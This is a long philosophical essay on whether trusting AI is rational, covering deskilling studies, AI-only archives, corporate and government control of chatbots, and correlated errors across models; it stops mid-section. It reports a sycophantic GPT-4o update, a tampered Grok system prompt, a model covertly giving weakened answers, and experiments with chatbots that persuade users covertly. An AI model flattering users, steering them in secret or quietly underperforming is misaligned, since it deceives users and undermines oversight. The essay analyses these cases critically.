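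Alston's requirement that a practice be socially established is harder for AI to meet. He thought a practice that had lasted for generations deserved to be taken seriously in a way that a private eccentricity, such as consulting sun-dried tomatoes about the stock market, didn't. Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years, and people rarely use the same version for more than a year. But asking an AI could become an established practice. Adams (1994), in *Religious Disagreements and Doxastic Practices*, agreed with Alston that people can be rational only through practices they learn from others, and children may already be learning from their parents to ask an AI.

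But age isn't very good evidence. Astrology has lasted for more than two thousand years, though its predictions do no better than chance when people test them. Alston could exclude astrology as demonstrably unreliable because of those tests. Nobody could exclude an AI for this reason if it answered only questions that people can't check, however often it was wrong.

### Rival religions and rival models

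The best-known objection to Alston is that other religions have similar practices that produce conflicting beliefs. J. L. Schellenberg pressed it in *Religious Experience and Religious Diversity* (1994). If a Christian can see that Hindus and Muslims have equally well-established ways of forming beliefs about the divine, why should she trust her own?

Alston conceded part of this. According to New Oxford Review's *Placing the Burden of Proof*, he concluded that religious diversity makes the Christian practice less rational, but not irrational, and that people in other religions may also continue with theirs. The reviewer found this weak but thought it might be the best conclusion available. In *Reply to commentators* (1994), Alston accepted that people disagree more about religion than about what they see, but denied that this necessarily overrides the practice.

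In the book he asked readers to imagine that some cultures saw the world as one continuous medium, thicker in some places than others, rather than as separate objects. If people in those cultures got around as well as everyone else and there was no neutral way to settle who was right, he thought each person would be sensible to stick with the way of seeing she had mastered.

Suppose that four AI systems, each with millions of satisfied users, name four different causes for a rare disease, and nobody can check. At most one is right, so a user with no reason to prefer her own system should be no more than 25% confident in its answer. Alston's reply would let her keep trusting it anyway.

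The reply seems much weaker when AI models disagree. A person who has learned to see in one way can't switch to another at will, and a Christian would have to change most of her life to become a practising Hindu. The user can put her question to all four systems in a couple of minutes and is as good at using the other three as her own, so she has nothing like the believer's reason to stay with one system. Alston's defence of religious practice therefore helps answer the objection that people can do without AI, but not the objection that models disagree.

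### What one person would lose

Most people would still lose fairly little by giving up AI. Gallup found that 16% of US employees used AI daily at work in August 2026, another 16% used it at least a few times a week, and 47% used it less than a few times a year or never. In November, Kemp (2026) reported for Gallup in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in mental effort.

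A national tracker estimated that AI took up 6.3% of US working hours in May and saved time equal to 2.2% of them, or about 53 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). The savings are very uneven, though. In a survey by Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026, *AI and Time at Work*), 9% of workers said AI saved them eight hours a week or more, and they accounted for over half of all the hours saved.

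Losing an hour or even a day each week is a substantial setback, but it doesn't stop anyone from explaining the world or planning for the future. A person would be more dependent if using AI had left her unable to do what she could do before. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes measuring the loss of AI's help separately from the loss of skill. Suppose a woman can judge 60% of news claims correctly by herself and 80% with AI. If she gives up AI after a year and is back at 60%, she has lost only AI's help. If she is at 50%, she has probably lost some skill as well. And if a year of practice without AI would have taken her to 70%, using it has kept her from improving, even if she is back at 60%.

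Short experiments have found that people do slightly worse at a task after AI help is taken away. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems and let a random half use an AI assistant that already had the answers, then removed it without warning. In their second experiment, which had 585 people in the final analysis, those who had used AI solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the others. People who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. But people chose how to use the AI, so it may not have caused the difference between these two groups.

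The session took about 15 minutes, which is long enough to get used to having help but probably too short for people to forget how to subtract fractions, so the result may reflect reduced effort more than lost ability. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for AI help more often when the penalty for asking was smaller, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone.

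Trattner thinks experiments like these don't by themselves establish lasting loss. He also describes a 30-month study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students, which estimated that taking up AI raised their homework scores and lowered their closed-book exam marks. This is more directly about whether people could do without AI, but the study didn't randomly assign students to use it, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how they would have done otherwise.

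### What a profession could lose

A profession can lose a skill even if no single member forgets much, because newcomers may never learn it. The most often cited evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

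Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marked suspicious spots on the screen. It was switched on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

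Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found them in 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). On days when the AI was on, the rate was 25.3%, so the doctors did no better with AI than before it was introduced.

This observational study does not establish that three months of AI made experienced doctors worse at their jobs, because other things changed between the two periods it compared. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the start of 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, about 74% more than in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each inspection took. They adjusted for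 the patients' age and sex, but the patients could have differed in other ways. Detection rates also fell the most at the centres where they were highest at the start, which could be partly due to chance, since an unusually good three months is likely to be followed by a more ordinary three.

A Norwegian trial took the AI away altogether. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations that found a growth of at least five millimetres:

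| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. The trial wasn't randomised either. Several of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

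The two results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop may be temporary and disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. If so, the doctors had come to rely on the system without losing their own skill at detection. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even found that doctors who trained with AI did better later, though they studied only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study.

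Evidence from an older technology is clearer. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system that didn't use AI for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The article also reports a trial in which software engineers who used AI learned less, though they didn't forget what they already knew. Those who did a coding task with AI scored 50% on a quiz about it afterwards, compared with 67% for those who did it without.

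A profession could plausibly come to depend on AI within a generation, even if nobody in it notices a decline. But accountants can relearn routine tasks, and hospitals can train doctors without AI. That would take years, and people might die as a result. This gives a hospital good reason to keep using a system that works, but it isn't evidence that the system works.

### A generation that can't read its own records

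No study can test what happens when a whole civilisation comes to depend on AI, so this case is hypothetical. Around 2060, governments move every medical, legal and weather record into a form that only AI systems can read, because it is much cheaper. They let the paper rot and stop training archivists. Ines, born in 2100, learned about the past from AI, like everyone she knows, and never thought of learning about it any other way.

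Ines wants to build a house by a river. The river floods badly about once a century, and nobody alive has seen it happen. The AI tells her that the water has never come above a certain line on the hillside. She has no other way to find out before she builds.

Enoch and Schechter's account fits Ines better than it fits anyone today. Reason requires her to plan, she uses AI as a basic source of belief, and she can plan successfully by using it if the records are sound. It is less clear whether she could succeed if the AI failed. People can learn about old floods from layers of silt in a riverbank, and nothing in Ines's eyes or brain prevents her from learning to read them. Enoch and Schechter say they mean what a person can do given her constitution, in a liberal but everyday sense, and admit that this is imprecise. If learning to read the silt would take her ten years, she arguably can't do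 it in time to build her house. But her country could train a few geologists, so it depends less on AI than she does.

Suppose that an error in 2070 lowered every flood level in the archive by two metres. Ines's life and experiences are the same, but her plan will now fail. She has been just as careful, but it isn't clear that she is still entitled to trust the AI. Enoch and Schechter face the same difficulty with a person deceived by a demon. They reply that a method may only need to succeed in circumstances close enough to the person's own, so Ines might keep her entitlement if the error could easily not have happened.

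The archive also affects whether anyone can vindicate the AI. Suppose that in 2060 officials compared the AI's version of 100,000 records with the paper originals and found almost no mistakes. That was a good argument for the AI's reliability, with no premise taken from the AI. But the report of the test now exists only in the archive, so Ines has to rely on the AI to read it, and the same argument is epistemically circular for her. She can still test the AI on tomorrow's weather, which gives some evidence that it is competent and honest, but she can't use the 2060 test, which checked the records directly. AI could therefore become unvindicable about the past without becoming any cleverer, because people threw away what they needed to check it.

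### Dependence that people create

Ines didn't choose to depend on AI, but her great-grandparents did. They still had the paper when they made that choice, so they could have planned well even if the AI had failed. The future need for AI therefore didn't entitle them to trust it, so they needed evidence, and they had some.

It is less clear whether their choice can justify her trust. If Reichenbach's blind man had sent a sighted guide home to save money, he would still be right to follow the path with his stick now, however foolish he was earlier. But Enoch and Schechter say that he isn't justified in believing the path will save him, because he can follow it without believing that. Ines can likewise build above the line without believing it is right, and keep a boat in case it is wrong.

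Destroying the paper also didn't make the AI more accurate. If there was a 90% chance in 2060 that its flood records were right, there was still a 90% chance after the paper was gone. The only change was that nobody could check them any more. I think this is the main reason to say that created dependence explains trust without justifying it.

Enoch and Schechter consider an extreme case of created dependence, in which a jealous god gives true beliefs to people who practise mystical contemplation and sabotages anyone who reasons normally. They doubt that a person who gets true beliefs only through the god's interference succeeds by using contemplation. That reply wouldn't apply if a company bought and shredded every paper archive, because Ines could still plan successfully by using the company's AI, if its records were sound. Their account might then give her an entitlement that exists only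 because of the shredding. That seems a reason to doubt that indispensability is enough, at least when someone has deliberately created it.

A defender of AI could reply that people also created their dependence on writing. Societies that once memorised their laws and genealogies began to write them down, and most lost the skill of memorising. Few people would conclude that trust in written records is a mere habit, which shows that created dependence doesn't make trust unjustified. But the people who depended on written records could still check them. Anyone who could read could compare two documents, and scribes in different cities kept copies that a forger would have had to find and alter.

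Ines's great-grandparents could have kept something similar with little effort. Suppose they had picked 1,000 flood records at random, sealed the paper in a vault and not told the AI which ones they were. Ines's neighbours could then open the vault and compare those records with the AI's version. They would need someone who could still read the handwriting, but if all 1,000 matched, they could be about 95% confident that the AI had altered fewer than one flood record in 300. They would depend on AI for their records as much as before, but they would have evidence that it was reliable, so they wouldn't need an entitlement to trust it without evidence.

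## Control by companies and governments

A mistake lowered the flood levels in Ines's archive, but whoever ran the AI could have lowered them on purpose, perhaps to sell land by the river. The change would have reached every reader at once, without notice, and no company or government has that kind of control over everyone's eyesight.

### Fooling the eye and changing it

People deceive each other's senses. A stage magician pretends to pass a coin to his left hand and keeps it in his right. He controls what reaches the audience's eyes, but not how their eyes work. This limits him, because he has to be present, someone in the wings may see the coin, and the audience can see coins normally after the show.

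To alter the source itself, he would have to do something like slip the audience a drug that kept them from seeing coins anywhere, however carefully they looked.

Anyone who puts false pages on the web may deceive a language model that searches it, much as a magician deceives the eye. The company that owns the model can also alter it. It can retrain the parameters, add a filter that blocks some users' requests, or rewrite the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that users don't normally see.

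A system prompt blurs the distinction slightly, because it adds text for the model to process without changing the parameters. But the user consults the chatbot as a whole, so for her a new system prompt changes how the source responds to every question.

### A more flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI retrained GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company released the new version to users on 24 and 25 April and didn't announce it because it expected the change to be subtle. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear, and it encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI thinks one cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had limited flattery.

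OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of early users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

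Someone who had used only this model for months might have noticed the new tone, but a new user had no earlier tone to compare. Noticing that a particular answer was wrong would have been harder. If a man asked whether he should leave his job to sell umbrellas and the model called the idea excellent, he would have needed another opinion to find out that it wasn't. A flattering model can also mislead far more people than a flattering friend can. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

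### Grok and the baseball question

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when people asked about something else, such as a baseball player's statistics.

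A user relying on Grok alone could have noticed that something was wrong, because the answer had nothing to do with baseball. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, the answer would have been relevant, and a user who knew nothing about the country would have had no reason to doubt it.

Neowin (2025) reported that the May change to Grok had bypassed xAI's review process and that the company didn't say who was responsible. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). After the May incident, it published Grok's system prompts and promised stricter reviews. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that this happened in July, after further changes, and that xAI removed a directive from Grok's instructions. Publishing the prompts had let outsiders read them,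 but it didn't prevent another bad one.

### Fable 5, weakened and then withdrawn

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a hidden restriction. If a user asked for help with cutting-edge AI development, the model would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling them, although users did see a notice for restricted requests about cybersecurity and biology. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), critics found the hidden restriction in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, which describes its safety testing. They protested within hours, and Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible.

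A user would have struggled to discover this from the answers, because a weakened answer looks like an ordinary mediocre one. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 requests would have had about a 26% chance of including even one affected request, and an investigator would still have had to recognise the answer as weakened.

A company can conceal a change without having sinister motives. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quoted in Willison (2026), gives Anthropic's practical reason for hiding the restriction. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes longer to get right, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and interfere with fewer harmless requests.

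On the evening of 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected partners could use. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered even Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so three days after the release it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a way around Fable's safeguards. The government didn't publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

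Access returned on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often, but users would see a notice each time.

Any user could tell that the models had gone, though not why. Their disappearance gave nobody a reason to disbelieve the answers they had already given, but it shows that a government could keep a model off the market until its owner changed it. In this case the change concerned computer security, and Anthropic announced it. A government could use the same power against a model whose answers about taxes or a war it disliked. The US government already takes an interest in the politics of AI. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) mentions a presidential order called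 "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government".

It is hard to estimate from these cases how common hidden changes are. People learned of these cases because the change was clumsy, the company disclosed it, or the product vanished. A narrow change that nobody disclosed could have gone unnoticed.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Even if an owner can secretly steer a model's answers, users may not change their views. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy when the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation in which it argued openly.

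The hidden arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and his colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they assign people to persuasive conversations that a chatbot can't force its users to have. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies hasn't appeared outside them.

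This is good evidence that a company could not easily change its customers' politics by slipping arguments into their chats. A one-point shift could still decide a close vote if it reached everyone. The effect may also have been small because people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot. If so, steering could work better on subjects they ask about every day.

The experiment also did not test factual questions. Its participants already had a view about the policy and could resist arguments against that view. A patient who asks whether a drug causes a rare disease usually has no prior view and wants the model to give her one.

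*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. Some people had an adviser that argued for the right answer in the early conversations, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the adviser with the good record persuaded them 67% of the time and the one with the bad record 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

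The questions were deliberately difficult. Students in a preliminary test got 47% right, when guessing would have given 50%. People also had a few minutes with each adviser rather than months. Still, they learned to distrust a bad adviser only when somebody gave them the right answers, which nobody can do for questions that people can't check. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, so the GPT-4o episode looks less harmless.

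A source that misleads people may gain their trust. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model that argued for or against it. Belief rose or fell accordingly, and people reported more trust in AI after the model promoted the theory than after it argued against it. Later corrections reversed the effect, but they required someone to know that a correction was needed.

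### Whether known control is a standing defeater

These cases suggest an argument against trusting AI at all. A user knows that someone else can change what the model tells her, on any subject and at any time, and that she may be unable to detect the change. So she always has a reason to doubt what it tells her, which epistemologists call a defeater.

But the mere possibility of interference can't be enough to rule out trust. A surgeon could in principle alter a sleeping patient's brain, but the patient may still trust his eyes in the morning if he has no reason to think anyone did so.

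Control by a company or government gives users more reason to doubt a model's answers on some subjects than on others. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time when nobody has interfered with its answers, and 40% of the time when somebody has. If a user asks how photosynthesis works, the chance of interference might be one in 1,000, and she should expect the answer to be right about 95% of the time. If she asks whether chatbots harm teenagers, a subject in which the model's owner has a large financial interest, she might put the chance of interference at 30%. She should then expect the answer to be right 78.5% of the time.

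Owners also have more opportunity to interfere where people can't check. If a company can update a woman's artificial eyes overnight, she can still trust them about doors, because she would bump into one if they were wrong. She has more reason to doubt them about distant things she can never touch, especially if the company would profit from her mistakes. People similarly can't check an AI's conclusion about the drug and the rare disease. If the AI's owner also sells the drug, that control does seem to defeat any default entitlement to believe the conclusion.

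So control by companies and governments is a standing reason not to trust what an AI says on some subjects, but it barely matters on others. Users can't always tell which subjects are affected, because the motive for changing an AI may be as unclear as the motive for the change to Grok.

People don't reliably treat control over an AI as a reason to doubt it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more open to its view. When asked why an AI is hard to persuade, many people described its position as hard-coded. They saw this as a reason not to argue, though they might have seen it as grounds for ignoring the AI's view.

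*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that showing people a chatbot's actual instructions, with a warning that it was meant to persuade them, reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues tested, while a simple label did little. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken its effect, which depended on the AI giving evidence and counterarguments. Perhaps people who weigh an argument for themselves care less about who is making it, just as nobody has to trust the author of a proof checked by the software Lean. However, the participants still had to take many of the AI's facts on trust.

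Warnings can also make people reject something true. DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans who held an economic view that most academic economists reject. ChatGPT was 28% less persuasive when people had first read that its training data favoured the opposing political party and seen a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. The share who completely gave up their original view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. The warning was a reason to doubt ChatGPT, but on these questions its arguments matched the expert consensus.

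### Newspapers, schools and encyclopedias

People learn a great deal from sources that somebody controls. Newspapers have owners, governments set school curricula and editors decide what goes into encyclopedias. Most people's knowledge of history comes from sources like these, so trusting a source can be reasonable even when someone else controls it.

Publishers control encyclopedias and newspapers too, so control alone isn't a sufficient reason to distrust AI. But a chatbot is easier to alter in secret than a printed encyclopedia. Once a library has bought a copy of the encyclopedia, the publisher can't change it, and a suspicious reader can compare it with an older edition. Everyone who buys a newspaper gets the same articles, so a reader who knows that one is wrong can complain in public. A chatbot writes a separate answer for each person, often in private, and when the company withdraws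 a version, users can no longer ask it the same question.

Changing a newspaper's coverage usually requires the cooperation of reporters and editors, any of whom might object or tell someone. By contrast, a single change to Grok's system prompt altered its answers to everyone on X before most Americans were awake.

Schools are a closer comparison, especially in a country where the government controls the schools, press and libraries. A child there may be blameless for believing what her teachers tell her, even when it is false. Once she learns that the government rewrites the history books, she has a reason to doubt what she is taught about the government, but not what she is taught about arithmetic. People who know how companies control AI are in a similar position to the child after she learns this. They can keep much of their trust in AI, but they need some way to find out where it is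 misplaced.

### Rival companies and downloaded models

Competition gives users one way to find out whether a company has changed its model's answers. During the Grok incident, anyone could have asked another chatbot about the baseball player. A user who regularly asks models from three companies important questions would probably notice such a change in one of them, unless the others made the same mistake for different reasons.

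A withdrawal is also less serious when other models remain available. Anthropic's other models stayed available in June 2026. Anthropic later found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in the report that led to the order.

Competition works less well against flattery. The people who tried the new GPT-4o before its release seemed to like it, so a company that competes for users may have an incentive to make its model more flattering. Competition also can't help when only one model can answer a question, and a government could order every company in its territory to make the same change.

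An open-weight model gives its users more protection because they can download the parameters and run them on their own computers, where nobody can alter them remotely. But the company could have trained the model to mislead people about some subject before releasing it, and users couldn't detect this by inspecting billions of parameters. A downloaded copy also keeps any unintended errors that later versions correct. If users rely on a hosting service because their computers aren't powerful enough, the service can add instructions or substitute another model.

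### Audits

Outside auditors could test a model, read its system prompt and then check that the company doesn't change either. For the last step they could use a *hash*, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file almost always produces a different hash. If auditors could continuously compare the hash of what the company was running with the hash of what they had tested, they would detect a change like Grok's within minutes. They would still have to work out whether the change was for the worse.

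Occasional inspections would miss many brief changes. If a harmful change lasted six hours and auditors checked once a day at a random time, they would have a one in four chance of catching it.

Another weakness is that an audit can rule out only the faults somebody has thought to look for, as the GPT-4o update illustrates. OpenAI made the change openly within the company and tested it, but had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Auditors who repeated the company's tests would probably have approved the update too. OpenAI concluded that its tests "won't catch everything".

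The auditors' independence also matters. Anthropic promised the US government early access to its strongest models so that officials could test them before release. It also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The center is part of the Department of Commerce, which had used export controls to force the model's withdrawal. Its researchers may be very good at finding security flaws, but they are badly placed to reassure a user who worries about government interference. An organisation such as METR is independent of both the company and the government, though it can examine only what the company shows it.

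Suppose these problems were solved, and a user trusted a model because good auditors had approved it. Whether her trust would still be basic depends partly on what the audit did for her. The shopper who distrusted her eyes under red lighting can trust them about the shirts again if she learns that the lights are ordinary. Her belief that a shirt is blue rests on what she sees, and the news about the lights only removes a doubt. In Audi's terms, her belief depends negatively on that news. If people have a default entitlement to believe AI, a clean audit could likewise remove the doubt that control raises.

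If people have no default entitlement to trust the model, the audit has to give them their reason to trust it. Trusting the model would then be like trusting a thermometer that someone else has calibrated. This seems to be the better description when people can't check the model's answers, because the case for a default entitlement is weak there.

A successful audit would count against AI being a basic source in Alston's sense, just as a favourable study of its training would, because it would support the model's reliability without relying on AI. The user would still have more reason to believe the model than she had before. But if auditors could judge the model's hardest answers only by asking another AI, the audit would depend on AI, and some company or government would control that second AI too.

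## Errors shared across models and versions

Someone who doubts an AI's answer can ask a second AI, but companies train their models on much of the same text, so the second may have learned the same mistake. By contrast, touch can correct sight when a straight stick looks bent where it enters water, because the water bends the light but doesn't change how straight the stick feels.

A second AI seems to be a proper check on the first only if it is a different source of belief, and it isn't obvious what counts as different. The source could be one version of a model, all the models a company has released in the same series, or all advanced AI.

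### The generality problem

Reliabilism has the same difficulty with ordinary eyesight. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) describe a woman called Smith who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes there is one near the house. A reliabilist wants to say her belief is justified because a reliable process produced it. But the events in her eyes and brain happened only once, and reliability is a tendency, so it must belong to some repeatable type of process.

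The process that produced Smith's belief belongs to several types. It was an instance of vision, which is fairly reliable, and of recognising a maple by the shape of its leaves, which is more reliable. Because she was looking through a window pane, it was also an instance of identifying a tree behind a solid object, which people are generally bad at. The *generality problem* for reliabilists is to say which of these types must be reliable for her belief to be justified.

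Conee and Feldman want a principle that picks the relevant type of process in every case and gives sensible verdicts, without resorting to types such as "belief based on good evidence". They argue that nobody has found one, and they call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". Everyday types are too broad, because a quick glance can justify believing that there is a tree in the garden but not that it has 4,000 leaves. Alston suggested that each process belongs to something like a natural kind, as each person belongs to the human species. Conee and Feldman reply that Smith's process belongs to several, because different sciences classify it as electrochemical, organic, perceptual and visual.

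A chemist who believes a model's claim about a molecule is in Smith's position. Her one question counts as consulting an AI, consulting a particular version, asking about chemistry, and asking about a molecule that nobody has measured. The model might be right 99% of the time on chemistry in general but 60% of the time on unmeasured molecules.

### When one model checks another

Suppose a user asks one company's model whether a drug causes a rare disease, then asks another company's model to check the answer. As with a chain of overseers, the check is circular if all AI counts as one source, and AI is then unvindicable on every question that only AI can check. If each model counts as a separate source, the check is not circular, and hardly any model is unvindicable, because somebody can usually ask a different one.

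Perception gives the same two answers. Touch can vindicate sight without a circle if they are two sources, but not if perception is one.

The definition doesn't determine whether the check is any good. Someone could download an open-weight model twice and have one copy check the other. Counting the copies as separate sources would make the check non-circular, but it would still be worthless because both copies contain the same errors. Feeling the stick is circular if perception is a single source, but it is still a good check. A more useful question is how likely the second source is to be wrong when the first one is.

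Researchers can estimate how far models share errors by testing them on questions with known answers. They often use the correlation between two models' errors, *r*, which is 0 if one model's mistakes don't help predict the other's and 1 if both are wrong on exactly the same questions. If two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and *r* is 0, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so an answer they agree on is right 98.8% of the time. If *r* is 0.6, both are right 86.4% of the time and both are wrong 6.4% of the time, so an agreed answer is right about 93% of the time. The second model's agreement then raises the user's confidence by about three percentage points instead of nearly nine.

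### How many models a panel is worth

A user might hope to make up for this by asking more models. Suppose *n* models estimate some quantity and she averages their answers. If each model's errors have variance σ² and every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With *m* fully independent models it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that the panel is worth:

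m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten models with *r* = 0.6 count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent models. As *n* grows, this number approaches 1/*r*, so even a million such models would count as fewer than 1.7.

The formula assumes that all the models' errors have the same variance and that every pair has the same correlation. Real panels don't fit these assumptions exactly, so people usually put in the average correlation and treat the result as an approximation. The approximation can be close. In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families judged how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether the first implies the second. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which the formula converts to 2.18 effective votes. A second method, which doesn't assume equal correlations, gave 2.16.

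All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of Kohli's 1,000 items. Judged against the majority view of 100 people, that answer was wrong on 9.1% of the 319. If the models' errors had been independent, it would have been wrong on about one in 5,000. Kohli estimated that ten people doing the same tasks would count as between four and six independent people, so people also share errors, but less than the models do.

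In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) expanded the panel to 32 models on similar tasks and found that it still counted as only about two.

### Newer and better models

Kohli's panel included several models that companies have since replaced. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.41 independent judges. Ten weaker judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of about 0.2 and counted as 3.5.

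Using models from different companies didn't help much either. In the same tests, strong models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three models from Google. Other studies do find that models in the same family are somewhat more alike. For 17 models that answer questions about images, *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports correlations of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them.

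Models' errors may be more correlated on questions about future events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o with a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. It cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), however, reports a correlation of only 0.12 between a Claude model and a Gemini model across 62 tasks, so the pair would count as about 1.8 independent models. Eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90 and would together count as about 1.1. A user can't assume that two models are nearly independent or nearly identical until somebody has compared them on the kind of question she is asking.

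Even a correct average may not show how often every model fails at once. Suppose three models each get half of their questions wrong, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter of them, so *r* is 0 for every pair. All three could be wrong on the same quarter of the questions, with a different model wrong alone on each of the other quarters. A user who asks all three would then get no right answer a quarter of the time. But if a different pair is wrong on each of three quarters, and no model is wrong on the last, the user always gets at least one right answer.

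Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general point and measures it on 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but even 3% is above the prediction.

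### Making the same mistake

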